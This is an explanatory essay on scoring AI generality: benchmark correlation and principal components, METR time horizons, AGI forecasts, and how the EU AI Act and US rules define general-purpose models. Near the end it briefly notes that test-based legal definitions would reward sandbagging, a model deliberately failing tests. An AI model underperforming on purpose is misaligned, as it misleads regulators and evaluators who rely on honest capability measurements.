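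They also say that the result doesn't depend on how tasks are labelled and is stable when the distribution of tasks changes. Renaming a task doesn't change the curve, but the example of the mathematics specialist shows that the claim about the distribution is too strong. Their objection to averages also applies to difficulty curves, since two agents with the same curve can fail in entirely different subjects.

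They also argue from learning theory that testing a model on n tasks, with m instances of each, reduces the error in its estimated performance by a factor of about √n compared with testing on one task. But an intermediate step of their proof splits the error into two parts, one that shrinks as m grows and one that shrinks only as n grows. Their final formula combines n and m in a way that loses this distinction. The distinction matters a lot in practice, because an evaluator who tests a million instances of each of ten randomly chosen tasks can estimate performance on those tasks precisely, but still has only ten tasks from which to estimate performance on others.

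### Finding a common factor

The other approach starts with the same kind of table that evaluators use to group tasks by results, with a column for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the rest, a single number per model can summarize most of the table, and the choice of domains matters less.

Principal component analysis is a common way to find that number. The analyst first puts the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The first component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could always increase the variation. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

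If two benchmarks have a positive correlation of r, the first component weights them equally and explains (1 + r)/2 of the total variance. It measures how strong a model is overall. The second component is the difference between the two scores, which shows which benchmark the model is relatively better at. When r is 0.8, the first component explains 90% of the variance and the second explains 10%.

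Unlike factor analysis, principal component analysis doesn't set aside the part of each score that is specific to one benchmark, so the two methods can give different percentages for the same data.

### How much one component explains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it.

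In August 2026, Zhu reported a larger share in *One Capability or Many?*, where the first component explained 79.4% of the variance across twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and included 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times.

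| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

The share depends on the tests as well as the models. Epoch's collection includes tests of video, computer use and a factory-building game, which may be why its figure is the lowest. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The *ADELE technical blog* criticizes this whole line of work on related grounds, arguing that factor analysis needs a set of tests covering most relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people. It also cites earlier studies' disagreement over the number of factors.

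### Time and size as common causes

In a table of phones from the last fifteen years, camera quality and battery life would be strongly correlated because both have improved over time, even though a better lens doesn't make a battery last longer. Among phones released in the same month, the correlation might disappear.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models span a wide range of release dates, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark.

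Analysts can remove the trend by predicting each score from the model's release date and subtracting the prediction from the actual score. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but this drop is uncertain because its 95% interval includes zero.

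Model size is another common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* concludes that the dominant factor in its benchmark data appears to be a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Many developers no longer publish this number, so Zhu used release dates instead.

A common factor remains after these corrections, but its cause is unclear. Newer models have better training data and methods, so removing the effect of release date removes some real improvement in general ability as well as coincidental correlation between scores.

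Krakauer also looks for specialisation by removing the first component and checking the correlations that remain. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then have negative correlations, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialised abilities hidden by the general one. The average is weak evidence for this, because when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the first component makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. A model that is above its expected score on one benchmark therefore has to be below it on others, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

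The correlations for individual pairs are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still had a positive correlation of 0.59, while the correlation between school arithmetic and graduate-level science was −0.80. The calculation alone wouldn't produce such a large difference, but 19 models are too few to be confident about it.

### Ranking models and finding their gaps

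The partition into domains matters less for ranking models when benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Suppose twelve benchmarks all have a correlation of 0.79 with one another, the average in Zhu's data. If one evaluator averages six of them and another averages the other six, the two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.96. The evaluators will put most models in nearly the same order, although closely matched models can still change places.

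The same data are consistent with large gaps in individual models' abilities. If one component explains 79% of the variance, the typical difference between a model's actual score and the score the component predicts is about 0.45 standard deviations. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 9 points. Some models' scores will differ from the prediction by much more on some benchmarks, and the overall number won't show which ones.

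Epoch's second component, which it calls "Claudiness", for example, gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts on a computer and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The component was only on the edge of statistical significance, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. It would have mattered a great deal to a customer who wanted a model to interpret videos.

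Zhu tested whether one number leaves out useful information. Four of the twelve benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or multi-step software tasks. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better on average for the eight academic and technical benchmarks.

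The improvement is small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Zhu also found that the four work benchmarks don't form a separate factor under the rule chosen before the analysis. That rule requires a factor to explain more variance than expected in random data, so it can miss differences that still help with prediction. Failing to find a second factor therefore doesn't prove that models differ in only one way.

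Epoch AI's index, which now uses 41 benchmarks, takes account of their difficulty as well as correlations. Epoch works out which benchmarks are harder by comparing models that have taken more than one of them, and gives models more credit for doing well on the hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, assumes that each model has a single level of capability. It reports that this single level predicts benchmark scores well, but acknowledges that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

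### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

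The difference matters most for domains that nobody has tested. In a deep world, a model that does well in ten domains will probably do well in an eleventh. In a contingent world, its performance in the eleventh depends on whether its developer worked on that domain, so a common factor found in the first ten does little to predict it.

Epoch treats Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent view, because focusing on coding agents apparently didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. But that spending also fits a mixture of the two views, in which training on one kind of task helps with others but not enough to satisfy customers.

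A good test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the common factor, that would support the deep view. Epoch points out that such a test is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. It also suspects that benchmarks on which leading models do badly get more attention, which would bias the set of tests.

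### A proposal for the EU AI Act

A common factor could also have legal consequences under the AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest using the first principal component to identify such models. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

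Their example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 (difficult mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming). The first component explains 69% of the variance and gives this formula:

score = 2.60 · MMLU-Pro + 3.27 · GPQA + 2.30 · MATH + 1.98 · HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark result is between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, gets a score of 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues use this score as an illustrative threshold, so any model that scores at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. They note that by July 2025 a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o1, would have been a more realistic reference, and they recommend updating the benchmarks and threshold every six months.

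The coefficients differ mainly because scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others. Once the benchmarks are on the same scale, each gets between 23% and 26% of the weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that a simple average would probably give much the same result, and offer a version with equal weights as an alternative. That version seems better for a legal test, because companies could calculate it without knowing which 33 models the regulator had used.

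Rankings in the example are fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark reverses the order of about 4% of model pairs, and keeping only two benchmarks reverses between 6% and 10%. But a legal threshold depends on the order of models close to it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just under GPT-4o, and two more percentage points on GPQA would have put it above GPT-4o.

The data also have faults. DeepSeek-R1 came third from the bottom because it kept running out of space before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a higher mathematics result than GPT-4o, which is almost certainly an error or the researchers' estimate for a missing value. Such errors can affect every model's score, because the weights come from the whole table. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept and say that a real version would need much more rigour.

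To save money, they suggest testing models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be exempt without further tests. An uneven model could therefore be exempt despite a high combined score. For example, a model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA, 90% on MATH and 95% on HumanEval would be exempt before anyone calculated its combined score of 2.65, which is far above the threshold and higher than all but two of the 33 models.

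A first component suits the legal question of how advanced a model is better than it suits a generality score, because it can't establish how broad the model is. All four benchmarks in the example use text, and none tests vision, hearing or memory from one day to the next. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend choosing the most diverse benchmarks possible and would add two tests of programming agents. Even with those additions, a model would lose no points for being unable to interpret a photograph.

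## Using generality scores in capability evaluation

Evaluators can use generality scores to compare models, track progress over several years and find weak domains that need closer testing. Because the score is a total over many domains, a high score does not show that a model is dangerous or can take over a profession.

### Comparing two models

Model A leads Model B by 0.100 under one reasonable partition and trails by 0.075 under another, so an evaluator should report the comparison as undecided. A ranking is worth publishing only if the same model leads under every partition on a list fixed in advance, and each lead is larger than the typical change from repeating the tests.

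The test setup can matter more than the partition. In ARC-AGI-3, agents explore unfamiliar environments and have to infer the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. At a competence threshold of 0.7, Astra would pass only with the adapter.

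METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, scores agents by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. This is an ability score read from a curve of success rate against task difficulty, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the horizon measures capability in a few related fields, not generality.

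METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new testing software for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Chance may explain some of these changes, since only GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had significantly different success rates in the two setups. The five models stayed in the same order, but two models with closer horizons might have switched places.

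### Linking old and new versions

When evaluators change the list of domains, new generality scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Suppose they add hearing to mathematics, language and vision. Model A can't process sound, so it scores 0 in hearing. A year later, its successor scores 0.1 higher than Model A in each of the old domains and 0.2 in hearing.

| | Three domains | Four domains |
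|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| Its successor | 0.700 | 0.575 |

Someone who compared Model A's published 0.600 with the successor's 0.575 would conclude that the newer model was worse, although it is better in every domain. Evaluators can prevent this by running several models on both versions and publishing both sets of scores. They need to include both weak and strong models, because a new version may affect their scores differently.

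In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the old series, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but they tended to be lower for older models and higher for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

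No single conversion factor links these two versions, because the factor is about 0.4 for that GPT-4 and 1.55 for GPT-5. For the years before 2023, METR joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones. The joined trend doubles every 196 days, the same as the original, but reusing the old estimates makes this agreement weaker evidence. If the new tasks would have lowered the three oldest models' estimates as they lowered GPT-4's, a full re-test would have produced a steeper trend.

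Changes like this affect forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines automated coding as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Its reasons for the shift include METR's new version, which changed the tasks, and strong results from new models.

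A series also becomes uninformative when a domain saturates, meaning that the best models solve nearly all its questions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded collection as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Near the ceiling, a few tasks and some statistical choices determine the result. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. *How to game the METR plot* objects that leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. One more success in 14 tasks raises the success rate by seven percentage points.

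Saturation is less of a problem for a count of competent domains. But once a model passes every domain, evaluators who want to keep tracking breadth have to add domains and link the versions again.

### Uneven abilities in strong models

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long each task takes a person.

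| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating computers and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

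A horizon isn't meaningful for video questions because the length of the video barely affects their difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind software. If both keep improving at that rate, it will stay two years behind and the ratio won't shrink. Self-driving would fall further behind, by a factor of about five each year.

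If a model has a time horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, the arithmetic mean is 51 minutes and the harmonic mean is about 4. An employer would learn little from either mean about how well the model does either kind of work.

The time horizons in the table are well out of date, and METR considered each benchmark's result noisy even at the time. Where METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, and notes that they barely cover the main skills of management and nursing. The large differences between domains are better supported than any particular horizon.

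Models can be uneven within a domain too. METR looked at GPT-5's repeated attempts at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate was therefore an average over tasks it did reliably, tasks it always failed and tasks in between.

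More recent evidence suggests a division that lists of subjects would not show. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if a program can check the result, such as whether new code runs faster. Open-ended tasks include choosing a research question and recognising that an approach has failed.

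Their main evidence is a study that all three also worked on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

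The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

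This is good evidence of a gap in those models, but showing that the gap is growing would require repeated tests over time. The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and developers have since released stronger models. METR's results offer some independent support, since its agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

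Evaluators who use a generality score should check the mix of tasks inside each domain. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on verifiable research tasks and 0.3 on open-ended ones. Its research score would be 0.84 if nine tenths of the tasks were verifiable, and 0.60 if half were. Evaluators tend to choose verifiable tasks because these are easy to mark, so they should report scores for the two kinds separately.

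### Milestones in forecasts

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold. According to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such declarations premature. The new DeepMind Institute, where Legg is a director, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. People who use different lists of abilities to define AGI can disagree about whether a model qualifies, even if they agree about everything it can do.

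Forecasting surveys have to be more explicit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

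This definition partitions tasks into occupations, which serve as the domains, and its aggregation function makes a system miss the milestone if it fails even one. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks and a system handles 18 of them, exactly the required 90%. If statisticians split it into two occupations of ten tasks each, and both failures fall in the same one, the system handles only 80% of that occupation and fails. Splitting can never help a system pass, because a system that handles 90% of each part also handles 90% of the whole.

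The number of occupations also matters. If a system had a 99% chance of passing each one independently, it would have a 64% chance of passing all 44 occupations in GDPval, but only a 2% chance of passing 400. Results in different occupations are correlated, so the real difference would be smaller.

The median expert in the survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. For experts, an 80% chance of the milestone and a 50% chance of reaching it by 2050 if it happens imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

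Legg is far more optimistic about a different milestone, "Minimal AGI". Digg reported in November 2026 that he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

Both milestones require breadth. To confirm that a system qualifies, Legg would check that it passes all the typical tasks and that teams with full access can't find a weak point after months of searching. The main difference is the standard of competence, which is a typical person for Legg and the top tenth of each profession for the survey. The survey also requires a commercial product, a limited cost and the agreement of most of the panel, each of which could delay the date.

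Different definitions probably can't explain a gap of more than twenty years between Legg's forecast and the experts' median. In the interview that The Decoder covers, Legg expected "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI is arguably harder than the survey's milestone because it includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, at least 16 years before the experts' median. Since Legg thinks a much stricter standard adds only a few years, most of the remaining gap seems to be a disagreement about how fast AI will improve, especially in its weakest domains.

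Recent forecasting records support expecting faster progress. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. But faster progress in software is weak evidence of how soon a system would master the last occupation it has to.

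AI can reach a milestone in one domain much sooner than in all of them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 an AI company would probably prefer automated researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. AI could still take much longer to reach a comparable milestone in every occupation, unless automated research quickly removes its remaining weaknesses.

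### Generality and danger

A narrow model can be dangerous. Suppose a model scores 0.95 at breaking into computer systems and 0.1 in nine other domains. Its arithmetic mean is 0.185, while an assistant that scores 0.5 in all ten has a mean of 0.5. The assistant ranks higher on generality, but the narrow model is more dangerous. A safety evaluator therefore needs the score in the hazardous domain, even if the model does poorly in the others.

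Tests for particular hazards are also easier to design. Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that performance is much easier to measure "when you have a very specific thing in mind". The DeepMind Institute names cybersecurity and biological threats among the risks, and both are specific enough to test directly. A generality score can't replace those tests.

Breadth still matters for safety because it makes a model's uses harder to foresee. A developer can list most of the ways people might use a chess program. A model competent in ten domains has 45 pairs of abilities that people can combine, and many more groups of three or more. Some combinations could be harmful even if no single ability is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that developers who build on general-purpose models may understand their own systems less well, including how to use them safely. They also warn that malicious users have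 more opportunities to corrupt a model's training data when it learns from many sources.

A generality score can help evaluators decide how widely to search for hazards. A broad model needs open-ended searches by people with varied expertise as well as the standard tests. A low score doesn't justify skipping the standard tests.

### What a published score must state

Open-ended tests need especially full reports because each run is different. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends specifying what the test measures, recording human interventions, releasing logs, monitoring runs live, rehearsing and reporting costs. In its first experiment, an agent published a simple iPhone app with one human intervention, which would not have been apparent if the result had been reported only as a "pass".

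Every published generality score should come with:

- the task range, including what it leaves out, such as physical work
- the partition, with the effective weight of each task
- the competence threshold in each domain, and the people or standard behind it
- the aggregation function, including how it treats a zero
- the testing conditions, such as the model version, tools, software, time, cost, number of attempts and human help
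- the lowest and highest results under other reasonable choices and, for a comparison, the range of the gap between the models

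## Writing generality into a legal definition

The EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to generality without specifying the tasks, domains or thresholds that an evaluator can publish with a generality score. A company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply only if the model meets the definition in Article 3(63) of the Act.

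### What Article 3(63) leaves open

To fall under the article, a model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Other developers must also be able to build it into a variety of systems. The article excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release. It mentions but doesn't require training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting some parts of the data from others.

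The European Commission, which enforces these duties, acknowledges that the article contains no specific criteria companies can use to assess their own models. Each key term corresponds to a choice that anyone building a generality score must make.

| Term in the Act | What an evaluator would have to specify |
|---|---|
| "significant generality" | The scale, and the score that counts as significant |
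| "competently" | The competence threshold, and the people or standard behind it |
| "wide range" | The number or share of tasks |
| "distinct tasks" | The rule for deciding when two tasks are different |

As with the invented Models A and B, the number of tasks a model performs competently depends on the threshold for competence and on how the tasks are divided. The article does not define the threshold, how to divide the tasks, or how many tasks count as a wide range.

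It is also unclear what "significant generality" adds to "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission treats them as separate conditions, and a model must meet both to qualify. But whenever the Commission explains why a particular kind of model is excluded, it relies only on the range of tasks.

The Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, are a little more concrete. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes recital 98, which says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, "should be considered to ...". Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

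A company can count parameters, but "a large amount of data" is as vague as "a wide range". Recital 98 also gives only a sufficient condition for generality, so it doesn't imply that a model with 900 million parameters is narrow.

### The Commission's compute test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets the definition. Many companies have to work out whether the duties apply to them, so the Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check. In paragraph 14, it rejects a precise list of required capabilities and tasks as "not feasible" because general-purpose models have such varied capabilities and uses.

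Instead, it uses an indicative test with two parts. The developer must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, to train the model. The model must also be able to generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

The Commission justifies the second part on the grounds that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives them such a wide range of capabilities. It considers image and video models typically narrower but still flexible enough to include.

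The first part, training compute, combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. For many large language models, the guidelines give the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with ten billion parameters reaches it after about 1.7 trillion.

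The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because it is typical of models with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. An annex estimates the compute for eight unnamed models of roughly that size. The largest, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and falls below the threshold. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and is above it, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the largest. A test based only on the one billion parameters in recital 98 would reverse both results.

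The annex also includes an image model that took 200,000 hours on graphics processors. If the processors ran at 50% of their peak speed, as the Commission assumes, the total is about 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold. At 45% it would be 0.97 × 10²³, just below. Companies may submit estimates with an error of up to 30%, so an estimate this close to the threshold can't establish which side the model falls on.

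The draft had a lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission also added the condition on outputs after the draft.

In a footnote, the Commission explains that academic groups and non-profits had trained several of the models behind the draft figure purely for research, using less than 10²³ FLOP. It decided that these models didn't represent the ones the Act should cover. This is a reasonable way to spare researchers from legal duties. But it concerns who trains the models rather than what the models can do, so the tenfold increase is not evidence that models between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP are narrow.

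Even the higher threshold covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that, when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much compute and another 126 that might have.

### Exceptions in both directions

The European Commission describes the test as "not an absolute rule" and allows for exceptional cases. A model that meets the test is not a general-purpose model if it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that fails the test is a general-purpose model if it has significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines give hypothetical examples, including the following.

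| Model | Training compute | Meets the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Likely |
| Trained on text, but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, because it generates text | Not if its tasks are narrow |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, because it generates images | Not if its tasks are narrow |
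| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, because sung lyrics are speech | Not if its tasks are narrow |
| Generates sound effects and poor-quality speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, because it generates speech | Not if its tasks are narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

In four of the seven rows, the compute test gives the opposite answer to the last column, and the Commission overrides the test because the model can only do "a narrow set of tasks". Most people would probably agree with the last column, but the Commission doesn't explain how many tasks make a set narrow, or how to count them. A transcription model might handle a hundred languages, medical dictation and courtroom recordings, which could count as one task or several hundred, depending on how the work is divided.

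The Commission seems to divide tasks more finely for images than for music. It includes text-to-image models because they can produce "a wide range of visual outputs", which it says can serve many distinct tasks. Music models can also produce varied outputs, from advertising jingles to film scores, yet the Commission gives music generation as an example of a narrow set of tasks. The difference may be justified, since people use pictures for more purposes, including diagrams, product designs and maps, but that is a judgement about breadth, which the compute test was meant to avoid.

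Classifying the sound-effects model also involves judging its competence. The Commission calls the model's speech low-quality because, for example, the content isn't consistent over a brief conversation, but doesn't say how consistent it would have to be.

The opposite exception is even less clear, because the guidelines give no example of a model that is general despite being trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the annex is an obvious candidate. Its developer would have to decide whether it is "exceptionally" general without knowing which tasks the Commission would count.

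The Commission also uses compute as a proxy for changes in generality. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. But a company could make a text model noticeably broader by training it to follow spoken instructions, using much less compute than that. Further training on medical data might make a model narrower, even if it used more than a third of the original compute.

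### Official lists and pass marks

Uuk and colleagues' 2023 paper on general-purpose AI systems, which appeared while the Act was still a draft, collects several other definitions that would deal with breadth more directly. One requires a pass mark on an official test suite, and another at least ten tasks from an official list.

The ten-task rule gives companies a clear number, but its strictness depends on how finely the list divides tasks. A model that transcribes twelve languages would have only one of the ten tasks it needs if the list had a single entry for transcription, but it would qualify if each language had its own entry. Splitting an entry can never lower a model's count, because a model that averages above the pass mark on the whole entry must score above it on at least one part. A more detailed list therefore makes "at least ten" easier to satisfy, and legislators would have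 to raise the number whenever officials expanded the list to keep the rule as strict.

If passing a test suite depends only on a model's average score, a specialized model can pass despite failing whole domains. Legislators who care about breadth would do better to count the domains in which a model is competent, or to set a minimum score for each domain.

Both rules would also reward sandbagging. An official list would still have an important advantage over the Commission's exceptions, because a company that disagreed with the result could point to the entry it disputed.

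### Two American definitions

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The wording closely follows a definition that the European Parliament proposed for the AI Act in 2023. Like Article 3(63), the California definition includes no measure of generality or range. It also refers to what the developer designed the model for, while Article 3(63) refers to the generality the model displays.

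The vague wording matters less in California because the law's main duties apply only to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Few companies can afford to train models above California's threshold, and those that can usually build models that are plainly general. Specialised models for speech, images or music are much more common at the EU's threshold, so the EU has to decide more borderline cases.

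President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered "dual-use foundation models". These models had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, apply across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose serious risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. The order's temporary reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data.

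The American reporting rules could have covered a model that only designs proteins, even though such a model would be too narrow for the EU's definition. For that kind of hazard, the separate biological threshold in the American rules seems more useful than a test of generality.

### Compute compared with direct measurement

The case for compute is mainly practical. A company can estimate it with one multiplication, without writing test questions or recruiting people for comparison. The European Commission expects companies to make this estimate before a large training run begins, so they can prepare their documentation in time, whereas benchmark results aren't available until there is a model to test. If a model deliberately fails a test, its training compute stays the same, although its developer can misreport the figure.

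Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so the Commission's test probably also gives a fair first guess for models trained on broad collections of text.

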